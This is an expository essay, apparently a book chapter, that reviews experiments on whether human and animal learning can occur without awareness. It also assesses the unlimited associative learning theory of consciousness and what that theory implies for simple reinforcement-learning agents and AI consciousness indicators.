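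Researchers can check whether people are aware of a symbol by what they report or by what they can do, which *Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates* calls subjective and objective criteria. People are unaware by the subjective criterion if they say they saw nothing. They are unaware by the objective criterion only if they can't tell two symbols apart better than chance when they have to guess. Some people who report seeing nothing still guess better than chance.

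If a test of awareness is insensitive, conscious learning will look unconscious. Mertens and Engelhard (2020), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning*, describe several ways this can happen. People may have forgotten what they noticed by the time they reach the questionnaire. The question may also be too specific. Someone who glimpsed a long, thin shape will truthfully deny having seen a snake, although the shape was enough to predict a shock. The result also depends on the cut-off for awareness. In one study from 2010, 8 of 10 people in the masking group counted as unaware by the researchers' standard, but only 4 of 10 did by a looser definition of awareness.

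Even a fairly good questionnaire can create an effect from nothing. Suppose that only people who notice the link between a tone and a shock ever learn to sweat at the tone. In a group of 100, 50 people notice it and their response to the tone rises by 30 units, while the other 50 show no change. If the questionnaire misses 10 of those who noticed, the group it labels unaware has 60 members and an average rise of

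10 × 30 / 60 = 5 units

The experimenter would report unconscious learning where none had occurred. David Shanks described this problem in 2017 as regression to the mean and suggested checking awareness with a second, independent test.

People can also predict shocks from the order of trials. Experimenters often avoid giving more than two shocks in a row, so a person who has just felt two can expect a safe trial without having seen any cue.

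A very strict awareness check risks the opposite mistake of discarding a real case of unconscious learning. If a person's brain can tell two symbols apart without any experience of them, an objective test will count that person as aware.

### Blinking at a tone

The best-known evidence for learning without awareness comes from a simple form of classical conditioning. A tone precedes a puff of air to the eye, and after enough pairings people blink at the tone. In delay conditioning, the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives. In trace conditioning, the tone stops half a second to a second earlier, so the nervous system has to keep a trace of it across the gap. Animals with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory of facts and events, can learn delay conditioning but not trace conditioning.

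*Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems* (Clark and Squire, 1998) compared amnesic patients with this kind of damage to healthy volunteers. The patients learned at a normal rate when the tone and the puff overlapped, but failed to learn when there was a gap. After the session, the volunteers answered questions about how the sounds and the puff were related in time. Their knowledge made no difference to delay conditioning, but only those who had worked out the relationship showed trace conditioning. Clark and Squire concluded that delay conditioning is automatic and that trace conditioning requires conscious knowledge. In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) include trace conditioning in a cluster of abilities they treat as a sign of consciousness in animals.

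The groups were very small. The delay comparison had seven aware volunteers, three unaware ones and four patients, according to Clark's slides, *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems*. Awareness might also explain the patients' success. Because they had amnesia, they could have noticed during the session that the tone predicted the puff and then forgotten it before anyone asked.

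Later experiments by the same group are harder to dismiss. *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning*, which Clark and Squire published in 1999, used a demanding second task to keep people from noticing the relationship. Distracted people still showed delay conditioning but not trace conditioning. In 2001 the group tested 20 people on each procedure, using a single tone. Awareness scores correlated with trace conditioning at 0.49 and with delay conditioning at −0.13.

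Another of their experiments tested whether blinking follows conscious expectation or the history of pairings. Only some tones came with a puff, in an irregular order. After several puffs in a row, people tend to expect a tone without a puff, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy, but the link between tone and puff should be strongest then. With delay conditioning, people blinked more after a run of puffs even though they expected a puff less. With trace conditioning, their blinks followed their expectations.

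#### The case against automatic blinking

Peter Lovibond and David Shanks reviewed the wider literature in 2002. They found that conditioning and awareness usually occur together, and they doubted that studies reporting otherwise had measured awareness well enough. Several laboratories have since failed to replicate Clark and Squire's delay result.

Lovibond and his colleagues (2013), in *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning*, tested 166 students, far more than earlier studies had. The students thought they were judging the volume of spoken letters and tones. Both delay and trace conditioning were stronger in those who afterwards knew what the tone predicted. Students who got three or fewer of five questions right counted as unaware, and they showed slight conditioning, just short of statistical significance. This effect shrank when the limit was lowered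 to two, as one would expect if the first cut-off had let some partly aware students into the unaware group.

A correlation doesn't establish that awareness causes the blinking, so Weidemann, Satkunarajah and Lovibond (2016), in *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, varied what they told people. They assigned 80 students to four groups of 20. All the students did two tasks at once, one about coloured shapes and one about tones and puffs of air, so they had to attend to both. One of the four shapes always came before the puff for the first three groups, while the shapes predicted nothing for the fourth. The researchers told the first group which shape came before the puff, the second only that the two tasks were related, and the third nothing. All 20 students in the first group became aware of the link, as did 16 in the second and 9 in the third.

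The fully informed students blinked more at the right shape from the first block of trials. Students who were told nothing did no better, even after 240 trials, than those for whom the shapes had no predictive value. The fifteen students in the second and third groups who remained unaware showed no reliable sign of conditioning.

The experiment is good evidence that conscious knowledge can cause the blink. It is weaker evidence that no automatic route exists, because with only 15 unaware students it could have missed a modest effect. Squire's group has also argued that telling several cues apart may need the conscious system, while a single tone doesn't. The study of 166 students used a single tone, so it counts against that defence. Weidemann and colleagues point out that researchers dispute whether the extra blinks after runs of puffs reflect learning, since a recent puff may simply make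 people readier to blink.

### Learned fear

Researchers can also replace the puff of air with a mild shock or a loud noise and measure signs of fear. Mertens and Engelhard collected 41 studies that had tried to hide the link between the cue and the unpleasant event, and judged that 39 had at least one methodological problem. The better a study's methods, the less likely it was to report unaware learning. The pattern of results also suggested that studies with positive findings had been easier to publish. Mertens and Engelhard concluded that there was no convincing evidence for unaware fear conditioning, which leaves open whether it ever happens.

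Whether unaware learning is detected may depend on the measure used. Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, recorded both sweating and startle, a reflex that makes people blink at a sudden noise and grows stronger when they are afraid. Sweating increased only in the 16 people who knew which cue predicted the shock, but startle showed learning in the 18 who didn't know as well. One part of the brain could have learned while the part responsible for reports did not. But Mertens and Engelhard looked for measures or conditions that reliably produce unaware learning and found none. They also note that trial order can explain some apparent cases of unaware learning, and cite Sevenster's study among those that indicate this.

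Newer studies still disagree. *Rapid Unconscious Acquisition of Conditioned Fear with Low-Spatial-Frequency but Emotionally Neutral Stimuli* reports that people acquired unconscious fear within a few trials and lost it soon after the unpleasant event stopped. For *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026) registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis later. They paired words with vibrations, followed by either a neutral sound or a loud noise, and interviewed people to find out who had understood the pattern. Brain recordings showed signs of learning in the 50 people who had understood it but not in the 31 who hadn't.

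### Winning money from symbols nobody saw

In classical conditioning, the puff or shock arrives whatever the person does. Learning from reward in the fuller sense requires a person to find out which actions bring reward. Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) reported in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* that people can do this with cues they don't see.

Twenty people played three sessions of a gambling game. On each trial, one of three symbols appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two masks. The player then chose between a safe response, which paid nothing, and a risky one. The risky response won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another, and changed nothing after the third. The players could see the result but not the symbol, so the researchers told them to follow their intuition.

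The players won £7.50 on average. They took the risk on about 24 of every 40 winning trials and 17 of every 40 losing ones, and by the end they were choosing correctly about 63 per cent of the time. When the symbols were made visible, the players said they had never seen them before, but they preferred those that had paid out. A simple program that stored one value per symbol and updated it by prediction error fitted their choices. Its values and errors also matched activity in the ventral striatum, a region that includes the nucleus accumbens. The brain seemed to have learned cached values for symbols the players had not consciously seen.

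To check for awareness, the researchers showed the players two masked symbols in turn and asked whether they differed. The players were right 48 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give. With 120 trials, the test could have missed a slight ability in any one player. Someone whose true accuracy was 55 per cent would have had about a four-in-five chance of passing as unaware. The group average makes it unlikely that most players had such an ability. The researchers had also excluded two people who could describe parts of the symbols and had won unusually large sums.

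#### Attempts to repeat the result

*Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* (Mastropasqua and Turatto, 2015) reported two experiments in which people again learned from hidden cues, but only when they were attending to the place where the cue appeared. Most results since then have been evidence against learning without awareness. *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (Skora, Yeomans and colleagues, 2021) reported no learning in two forms of the task, one modelled on the 2008 game, when the experimenters controlled awareness carefully.

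In *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022) had people play a similar game with two symbols, one always good and one always bad. To check awareness, they asked people after each choice whether the symbol was symmetrical and whether they were guessing. The researchers removed trials on which a person was both right about the symmetry and confident, and excluded people who had many such trials. The remaining 27 people took the risk about as readily with the bad symbol as with the good one.

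Failing to find learning may only mean that there was too little data. Skora and colleagues therefore compared the hypothesis of no learning with the hypothesis of learning on the scale that the 2008 study would predict. The results were nearly four times as probable if there was no learning. The researchers also recorded heart rate, which normally slows more after a bad outcome than a good one. It did so on trials where people had seen the symbol. On the other trials, it slowed equally after both outcomes, so it gave no evidence that people had expected one more than the other.

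People in this study showed no clear learning on the aware trials either, perhaps because some had very few of them. This limits the comparison, since a task that doesn't show conscious learning is not ideal for detecting unconscious learning.

The most direct test came from Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023), who repeated the 2008 experiment, *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, as a registered replication. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the attempt as a failure that found "evidence for absence of unconscious learning". The original positive result came from 20 people and is now hard to rely on.

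#### What the failures mean

Skora and colleagues suggest that consciousness may be necessary for this kind of learning because a person has to connect a symbol, an action and a result that occur at different times. Several theories of consciousness hold that unconscious brain activity is brief and local, while conscious activity lasts longer and lets distant areas exchange information.

If those theories are right, they explain why human brains need awareness for the task, but they don't show that every learner needs it. A program that uses the temporal-difference rule can connect a cue with a later reward, and it can hold the cue in memory across a gap by storing a number. The rule doesn't use experiences, though whether such a program has them is a separate question.

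Another possible explanation of the failures is simpler: the symbols were too weak to learn from. Masking hides a symbol by cutting short the brain's response to it, so either the weak response or the lack of awareness could prevent learning. Similarly, a rat's failure to learn about a faint tone wouldn't show that learning in general needs loud sounds. Skora and colleagues consider this possibility and reply that equally faint symbols have produced simpler kinds of unconscious learning. They also acknowledge that learning from hidden cues may need many more trials than the 120 they used.

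In a later study, *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, Skora, Scott and Jocham found that people also failed to respond correctly to masked symbols whose meaning they had already learned in plain view. *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, by Höhmann, Jocham and Skora, extends the finding to habits. These people already knew what the symbols meant, so their failure can't be a failure of learning. Perhaps acting on a symbol requires awareness of it, or perhaps too little information about the masked symbol reached the parts of the brain that choose actions. If the second explanation is right, the earlier experiments were not good tests of whether learning needs consciousness.

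A better test would use a strong cue that the person is still unaware of. Alfons Hamm and colleagues reported something close to this in 2003, in a man blinded by damage to the visual areas of his brain. He startled more strongly during a visual cue that had preceded shocks, although he said he couldn't see it. The study tested one reflex in one patient, and he didn't have to choose anything.

### A leg that learns without a brain

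In 1962 Adrian Horridge removed the heads of cockroaches and locusts and hung the bodies above a dish of salt water. An insect's nerve cord has its own clusters of nerve cells, which can keep the legs moving for some time after the head is removed. Whenever a leg drooped far enough for a wire on it to touch the water, the leg received a shock. Over about half an hour, the insects began to hold the leg up and received far fewer shocks.

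That alone wouldn't show learning from consequences, since repeated shocks might make any leg tense up. Horridge therefore wired each trained insect to a partner, an arrangement called a yoked control. Both received a shock whenever the trained insect's leg dropped, so they were shocked at the same moments, but only the trained insect could affect the shocks.

A shock makes a leg jerk upwards, and the trained insect always received its shocks when its leg was down, so the reflex could have kept its leg up during training without any learning. After training, Horridge therefore disconnected the pairs and gave each insect a shock whenever its own leg dropped. The insects that had controlled the shocks earlier now received fewer than their partners did.

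James Grau and colleagues found the same kind of learning in rats in the 1990s. They cut the spinal cord high in the back, so the brain and hind legs could no longer exchange signals through it. A hind leg received a shock whenever it hung down, and within half an hour the rats were holding it up for longer and longer. Yoked rats, which received the same shocks regardless of leg position, did not. When the yoked rats could later control the shocks, they still failed to learn. In other experiments from the same laboratory, a few minutes of uncontrollable shock prevented learning a day later. The cord evidently responded to the relation between the leg's position and the shock, not just to the number of shocks.

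In the terms used here, the cord is a reward learner, and the shock is a negative reward. Nothing suggests that the cord has a world model. It may not even need a cached value, since it could learn by strengthening whichever posture isn't followed by shocks. The signals reached the cord at full strength, unlike those from a masked symbol. If the cord has no experiences, then at least some learning from reward doesn't require experience.

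A few people have denied that the cord has no experiences. In 1853 the physiologist Eduard Pflüger saw that a frog without a brain would wipe acid off its skin, and would use the other leg if the nearer one was missing. He concluded that the spinal cord had a kind of consciousness. The philosopher Hermann Lotze answered that the frog might be carrying out routines it had acquired while its brain was intact. That answer works less well for Grau's rats, which learned the response after the cut. But the learning is so limited that a simple mechanism could account for it, and people with complete spinal injuries report no feeling from the part of the body below. (They would presumably report none even if the cord did feel something, because it has no way to tell them.)

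A critic can accept all this and still hold that intelligence requires consciousness. The cord learned a single posture in response to a single kind of shock. It would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, and it shows some learning on Chollet's, but over a tiny range of tasks. It passes no test for beliefs about outcomes. The cord is a counterexample to the claim that all learning from reward needs a brain, but it is a poor counterexample to any claim about intelligence as most people understand it.

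### Sleepers and unresponsive patients

Sleeping people have intact brains and can still respond to strong signals. Even when asleep, they sniff more deeply at pleasant smells than at unpleasant ones. In an experiment published in 2012, Anat Arzi and colleagues played tones to sleepers and followed each with a pleasant or an unpleasant smell. Later that night, with no smell present, the sleepers sniffed more deeply at tones that had come before pleasant smells than at tones that had come before unpleasant ones. The difference was still there after they woke, although they didn't know they had learned anything.

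There was a gap between the tone and the smell, so this was a form of trace conditioning. If the sleepers had no conscious knowledge of the pairing at the time, the result conflicts with the view that trace conditioning always needs such knowledge. But they may have had some. People forget most of their dreams, so a sleeper who remembers nothing in the morning may have forgotten what they knew, as may a person who fills in a questionnaire too late.

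In 2009 Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues tried trace conditioning with patients whose brain injuries had left them vegetative or minimally conscious. Vegetative patients open their eyes and have sleep-wake cycles but show no sign of awareness. The patients heard a tone and, after a gap, felt a puff of air to the eye. Some began to tense the muscles around the eye after the tone, and more strongly as the puff approached. They responded much less to a different tone that was never followed by a puff. Healthy volunteers under a general anaesthetic did not learn this response.

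Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Bekinschtein and colleagues started from Clark and Squire's finding and reasoned that if trace conditioning requires awareness, patients who learn may be partly conscious. Consistent with this, the patients who learned in their study were more likely to recover. *Fishnition* starts from the diagnosis and argues that if vegetative patients are unconscious and still learn, trace conditioning doesn't require consciousness.

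The first argument depends on experiments in which small groups of healthy people filled in questionnaires. The second depends on the diagnosis of a vegetative state, which doctors often get wrong. In a separate 2009 study, about four in ten patients diagnosed as vegetative showed signs of awareness when examined more carefully. The evidence from anaesthetised volunteers is also inconclusive, because the drug reduces activity in much of the brain and may have blocked learning directly rather than by removing awareness.

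## Whether complex learning is a sign of consciousness

Bekinschtein argued from a form of learning to consciousness in unresponsive patients. The neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary theorist Eva Jablonka make a similar inference about animals. In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), they propose that any animal capable of "unlimited associative learning", their term for a certain open-ended kind of learning, is conscious. They restated the theory with the philosopher Jonathan Birch in a 2020 paper, which drew nine published commentaries.

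### Five features

Birch and colleagues list five features that set this learning apart from simpler kinds. Suppose a young bird is finding out about insects.

- **Compound stimuli.** The bird can learn about a combination. Yellow insects are harmless and so are buzzing ones, but a yellow insect that buzzes will sting.
- **Novel stimuli.** The bird has no inborn reaction to this insect and no earlier experience of it.
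- **Second-order conditioning.** What the bird has learned can support further learning. If wasps come out of a certain kind of hole, the bird starts to avoid such holes, although no hole has ever stung it.
- **Trace conditioning.** The bird can connect two events with a gap between them.
- **Quick revaluation.** When something becomes better or worse, the bird's behaviour soon follows. Outcome devaluation is their example.

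"Unlimited" here means that the limit is too high for any real animal to come near it. If the things a bird meets differ in 30 features, each present or absent, there are about a billion possible combinations. A bird that learned about a new one every second would need 34 years to learn about them all.

*In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (Birch, 2019), a review of the book, gives only the first three features. The list has since grown, and adding the fifth feature greatly changes which simple learners qualify.

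### From learning to consciousness

Ginsburg and Jablonka took their method from research on the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree on a list of capacities that together are enough for it, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction. The chemist Tibor Gánti looked for a single property that nothing could have unless living things with all these capacities existed. He chose unlimited heredity, the ability to pass on a practically endless range of variations. Ginsburg and Jablonka call such a property a transition marker. Its presence shows that the change from non-living to living has already happened, possibly much earlier.

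For consciousness, Birch and colleagues list eight capacities and explain why unlimited associative learning should need each of them.

| Capacity | Why the learning should need it |
|---|---|
| Global accessibility (perception, memory and evaluation share information) | To combine what different senses provide |
| Binding | To treat "yellow and buzzing" as one object |
| Selective attention | To pick the object out from its background |
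| Intentionality (representing the world and one's own body) | To store what goes with what |
| Integration over time | To learn chains of events |
| An evaluative system | To register outcomes as good or bad |
| Agency and embodiment | To choose actions and learn about them |
| A distinction between self and other | To separate the effects of one's own movements from outside events |

The argument then has two premises:

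1. Any living animal with all eight capacities is conscious.
2. Any animal that has evolved unlimited associative learning has all eight capacities.
3. Therefore, any animal that has evolved unlimited associative learning is conscious.

Both premises are about living things under the actual laws of nature, so someone who thinks philosophical zombies are possible in some other world can still accept the premises.

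#### Which animals qualify

Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that this kind of learning is present in most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honeybees and fruit flies), and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. They think it is probably absent in sea slugs, earthworms and their relatives, and roundworms, which seem to learn in more limited ways. The three groups that qualify are only distantly related, which suggests that consciousness evolved at least three times. In vertebrates it would have appeared no later than the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago.

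None of this is a reason to call a sea slug unconscious. Complex learning is good evidence of consciousness, but its absence is not evidence against it, just as a person's silence on a train is no evidence that she can't speak Portuguese. When a commentator urged Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka to rule out consciousness in animals without internal maps of their bodies and surroundings, they declined (*The learning-consciousness connection*, 2021). One experiment reported associative learning in peas, but another researcher failed to replicate it, and they know of no evidence that any plant can learn to associate events separated by a gap in time. They conclude only that there is no evidence of consciousness in plants, not that plants lack it.

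### Are the eight capacities enough?

The first premise has attracted the most criticism. Brown, LeDoux and Rosenthal object in *The Extra Ingredient* that each of the eight capacities can occur without consciousness. People can attend to objects they don't consciously see. The brain's cerebellum combines movement signals over time unconsciously, and the immune system distinguishes self from other. Brown and colleagues see no reason to think that combining all eight capacities would produce consciousness.

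The examples don't refute the premise. Flour, water and yeast are not bread, but people can make bread from them. An immune response is also very different from what Birch and colleagues mean by telling one's own movements from outside events. But Brown and colleagues are right that the premise needs an argument. In 2020 its main support was that proponents of many different theories could accept it, and people can agree on a premise without good evidence for it.

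In their reply, Birch and colleagues try to show that the capacities belong together. They describe a minimal architecture in which a central unit exchanges signals with systems for sensing, movement, memory and evaluation. To arrive at it, they start with a conscious human and remove whatever seems unnecessary for experience, including language, planning, mental imagery and the ability to infer what others are thinking. People who temporarily lost their language have later reported that they were conscious throughout, and some people have no mental imagery.

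This reasoning has a gap, because consciousness may survive the loss of any one of these abilities but not the loss of most of them. A person without language still has planning and imagery, and a person without imagery still has language. These cases don't show what would be left if someone lost all these abilities at once.

In *Perceptual awareness or phenomenal consciousness?*, Masciari and Carruthers (2021) present a similar point as a dilemma. If the theory is only about a kind of perceptual awareness that psychologists can define by what it does, it may well be true, but it doesn't address whether animals have experiences. If it is about experience, it assumes what it needs to prove. Everyone agrees that humans have the eight capacities and are conscious, but nobody has established how far each capacity can be reduced before experience disappears. Birch and colleagues reply that they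 do mean experience, and that their minimal version of the capacities is still enough for it. I think the criticism still holds, because whether a bee's version is enough is the question in dispute.

#### Awareness of one's own states

Brown and colleagues also think the list leaves something out. They hold a higher-order theory, on which a mental state is conscious only if the creature is suitably aware of being in it. Someone who sees a word subliminally is unaware of seeing it and will sincerely deny having seen anything. On their view, this lack of awareness makes the seeing unconscious.

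Birch and colleagues reply with a puzzle for versions of the theory in which the awareness is a thought. Suppose a woman sees a blue sky but thinks she is seeing a red one. If she experiences blue, the content of the thought made no difference, and it is unclear why she needed the thought. If she experiences red, then thoughts determine what experience is like. But people can see perhaps a million shades and have concepts for very few of them, so their thoughts are too coarse to do this.

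The puzzle is a difficulty for those versions, but not for every version. Hakwan Lau has proposed that the brain merely tags some of its perceptual states as reliable reflections of the world. Such a tag doesn't describe the sky, so it can't conflict with what the woman sees.

### Does the learning need all eight?

Irvine (2021), in *Assessing unlimited associative learning as a transition marker*, finds that the eight capacities fall into two groups. Those in the first group are close to restatements of the five features. Learning about compounds is the obvious test for binding, as trace conditioning is for integration over time. The second premise is fairly safe for these capacities, but only because the marker repeats part of the list of features.

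The premise is less secure for agency, embodiment and the distinction between self and other. Irvine thinks the ability to represent one's own body moving through space and to choose actions for a goal would be a better marker of these. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Learning and the biology of consciousness*, also accepts that the capacities matter but gives this kind of learning a smaller role. An animal that moves fast must constantly distinguish the sensations it causes from those it doesn't, whether or not it learns anything. Birch and colleagues grant that this need may have driven Cambrian evolution more than learning did. They resist making spatial vision a requirement because an animal that relied on smell and touch might also be conscious.

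*Designing Brains for Pain* describes an apparent counterexample. Experimenters used electric shocks to teach octopuses not to attack a red ball, and the octopuses kept approaching white ones. Ginsburg and Jablonka counted this as learning about a compound of brightness and shape. Other researchers concluded that a simple feed-forward model, in which signals travel only one way, could account for such learning. If so, the learning would not require a central unit that exchanges signals with everything else.

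The experiment is a weak test of the premise, though, because both balls had the same shape, so an octopus could pass the test by attending to brightness alone. To show that it had learned about the combination, it would have to avoid a red ball while still attacking white balls and red cubes. The finding therefore weakens one piece of evidence about octopuses more than it weakens the claim that compound learning needs a complex architecture.

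#### Testing the link in people

Birch and colleagues predict that people can never manage the advanced forms of learning with a stimulus they do not consciously perceive, even if they manage simpler ones. Experiments on humans could refute this. The disputes over blinking and hidden symbols show that even some simple learning may fail without conscious perception. Birch and colleagues take those failures as support, along with a 2018 study in which people had to be aware of a cue to learn quickly that its meaning had reversed.

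The full prediction remains untested. When Birch reviewed the evidence in 2019, two experiments came closest. In one, people learned to fear hidden pictures. In the other, they linked hidden pictures of professions with names spoken too faintly to notice. Both experiments used new, compound stimuli, but neither included second-order conditioning, and Birch knew of no experiment that had looked for it with hidden stimuli.

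Browning and Veit (2021) argue in *Evolutionary biology meets consciousness* that complex learning could still be a marker of consciousness even if an experiment showed people doing it unconsciously. Those people would still have brains that support consciousness, and perhaps only such brains can learn in this way. This defence is coherent, but it abandons Birch and colleagues' prediction that people cannot do such learning unconsciously. Without that prediction, it is hard to see what result in humans would count against the theory.

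### Do the five features come as a set?

Even if the theory is true, it could be impossible to apply, because nobody has tested any animal for all five features together. Researchers have found the features in separate experiments. Honeybees can learn about new compound patterns by sight, and they can do second-order conditioning with smells. They can probably do trace conditioning with smells too, although it is hard to be sure that a smell has gone before the reward arrives. Birch and colleagues acknowledge that bees might learn about sights and smells through different mechanisms, neither of which has all five features.

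They therefore need the features to form a cluster, so that finding some of them makes the rest likely. Suppose the evidence gives each feature an 80 per cent chance of being present in bees. The chance that bees have all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, if the features are independent, but 80 per cent if they always occur together.

The argument that these features form a cluster is that each makes others easier. An animal that recognises a wasp from a glimpse of yellow has already associated the part with the whole, and to compare two patterns, it must remember one while looking at the other. If so, the features should develop together in young animals, occur together across species, and be impaired together by brain damage. Damage to the hippocampus, for example, impairs trace conditioning, so it should also impair second-order conditioning and learning about new compounds.

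The correlation needn't be perfect, and some evidence suggests it isn't. Pond snails can do second-order conditioning with simple tastes, although they belong to a group that Ginsburg and Jablonka leave out. Rats that have earned hundreds of pellets keep pressing for pellets they no longer want, so even an animal with the fifth feature doesn't always use it. Neither case refutes the claim, but until someone compares many species on all five features, it is only a reasonable guess that bees have them all.

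### Two simple learners take the test

The five features can also be applied to the agents in the T-shaped maze. A learner of cached values does surprisingly well.

A simple learner can learn about compounds if it stores a separate value for each combination, and about new stimuli if it starts their values at 0. The temporal-difference rule also produces second-order conditioning. Once a tone has a high value because it predicted food, a light presented just before the tone gains value too, even if the light is never followed by food. For trace conditioning, the learner only needs some record of the tone among its inputs after the tone has stopped.

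The fifth feature is harder to judge because it covers two abilities. One is reversal learning, in which an animal that has learned "left is good, right is bad" quickly adjusts when the two swap. A learner of cached values can do this if its learning rate is high. At a rate of 0.9, one unrewarded visit lowers the value of turning left from 1 to 0.1. The other is responding to devaluation before trying the action again, which a learner of cached values can't do because a cached value changes only after a fresh try.

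| Test | Learner of cached values | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| New compound stimuli | Yes | Yes |
| Second-order conditioning | Yes | Yes |
| Trace conditioning | Yes, with a memory of the cue | Yes, with a memory of the cue |
| Revaluation after fresh experience | Yes, with a high learning rate | Yes |
| Revaluation before any fresh experience | No | Yes |

The two agents differ only in the last row. A very simple program would pass if the test were the three features in Birch's review, or if reversal learning were used to test for revaluation. Even the strict test doesn't require a search through future steps, since the successor representation passes without one.

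#### The answer about artificial learners

If a few lines of code can pass, this learning doesn't seem to need the eight capacities. Birch and colleagues anticipate this objection and compare such a program to a virus. A virus has unlimited heredity but, on most views, isn't alive. It depends on living hosts, so there could be no viruses in a world that had never contained life. Similarly, engineers might build a program that has unlimited associative learning without the eight capacities, but the program would owe its ability to the engineers, who are conscious. They claim only that evolution could not have produced this learning *first* in creatures without experience.

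The reply protects the theory from the counterexample, but it also means that a program's success on all five tests is no evidence that it is conscious. Failure isn't evidence against consciousness either, since the theory never treated the marker's absence as a sign that consciousness is absent.

This learning can have simple causes, as it does in some programs, and the reply does not rule out that such a cause evolved in animals. Birch and colleagues see no reason to think that one-way architectures for this learning could realistically have evolved. Their view is plausible for an animal that has to use the same small brain for seeing, moving and feeding, but nobody has tested this claim about evolution, and the second premise depends on it.

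Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) argue in *When Will Robots Be Sentient?* that general learning requires the full architecture, and that a machine with it would need an ultimate value, such as its own persistence, to give its behaviour a shared context. It might also need a body made of soft materials that respond to many conditions around it. They think building such a robot would bring engineers closer to a sentient machine. A program that learns a maze for a reward of 1 has no such value, unless the designer's reward happens to provide it.

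### The same agents under other theories

Global workspace theory is closest to Ginsburg and Jablonka's account. On this theory, the brain contains many specialised systems, and a perception becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Consciousness would then depend on how an agent's parts exchange information, not on planning as such. A learner of cached values that goes straight from "at the junction" to "turn left" has nothing that needs sharing. A planner may have no workspace either, if a single routine does the predicting, evaluating and choosing. Two agents could therefore behave the same way but differ in how their parts exchange information. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) applies the theory to agents built around language models.

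Other theories give the same learning much less weight. Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, asks which of them would treat trace conditioning as evidence of consciousness. In his view, it is evidence only if there is probably some explanatory connection between the two, not just a correlation. For example, a man who regularly takes his wife's contraceptive pills is extremely likely not to become pregnant, but the pills aren't evidence for this because they have nothing to do with why he won't.

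Global workspace theory connects learning across a gap between a cue and its outcome to consciousness, since the animal must hold the cue in working memory, which amounts to having it in the workspace. Recurrent processing theory doesn't provide this connection, because on that theory seeing becomes conscious when later stages of visual processing send signals back to earlier ones, whatever working memory does afterwards. Most higher-order theories don't provide it either, because they require an animal to represent itself as being in a state such as seeing. Fruit flies can learn across gaps of up to 20 seconds, but there is no evidence that they can represent themselves in this way. Gottlieb concludes that this kind of learning, though meant to be a theory-neutral marker of consciousness, depends heavily on one family of theories for that role.

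He uses a demanding notion of evidence. On a weaker notion, anything that makes a claim more probable is evidence for it. Someone who accepts the weaker notion could still count the fly's learning as slight evidence that the fly is conscious, but how much it counted would depend on their confidence in global workspace theory.

#### Self-model theories

Two further theories tie consciousness to a self-model. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger holds that a creature has a conscious self when it has a model of itself that it can't recognise as a model. The creature therefore takes itself to be in direct contact with a self. An agent that only tracks its battery charge, or a cricket that discounts its own song, has information about itself but falls well short of having such a model.

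The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention, which he calls an attention schema. The model leaves out the neurons and represents attention as a kind of inner grasp of things. According to Graziano, this is why people insist they have subjective awareness.

An attention schema can be very simple. In 2021 Andrew Wilterson and Graziano trained reinforcement learners to catch a falling ball on a noisy screen, with a small movable window in which the picture was clear. Learners that were given the window's position learned to keep it on the ball, and those without that information did much worse. The experiment supports the claim that a model of attention helps to control attention. It doesn't show that the successful program was aware of the ball, and its schema lacked most of what Graziano thinks leads people to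 say they are aware.

So theorists can disagree about whether the same simple agent is conscious. A planner with a good memory and no information about itself might come close to meeting a workspace theorist's criteria, but it would fail outright by those of Metzinger, Graziano and most higher-order theorists.

### Counting indicators

If theories of consciousness disagree and none is generally accepted, one option is to use several at once. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues did this for artificial systems in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. They worked out what each of several scientific theories would require of a computer program, and derived 14 indicator properties. The more of these a system has, the stronger a candidate for consciousness it is. They judged that no system of the time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building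 one.

Two indicators bear directly on reward learners. The first is agency, which means learning from feedback and choosing outputs to pursue goals, especially by responding flexibly to competing goals. Ordinary reinforcement learning, including the learner of cached values, arguably meets the basic part of this indicator. An agent that switches between seeking food and seeking water as its needs change meets more of it. The second is embodiment, in the sense of modelling how one's outputs affect one's inputs and using that model in perception or control. A learner of cached values has no such model, but a planner that predicts what it will see after turning left has at least part of one.

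Most of the others concern workspaces, feedback within perception, monitoring one's own perceptual states, or a model of attention. Neither agent in the maze needs any of these.

One met indicator may be worth very little. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a program a 10 per cent chance of being conscious before checking for agency, and thinks that 95 per cent of conscious programs would have it, as would 90 per cent of unconscious ones. Finding agency raises the chance to

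(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.105

or 10.5 per cent. Learning from reward is so common among programs that it can't do much to pick out conscious ones.

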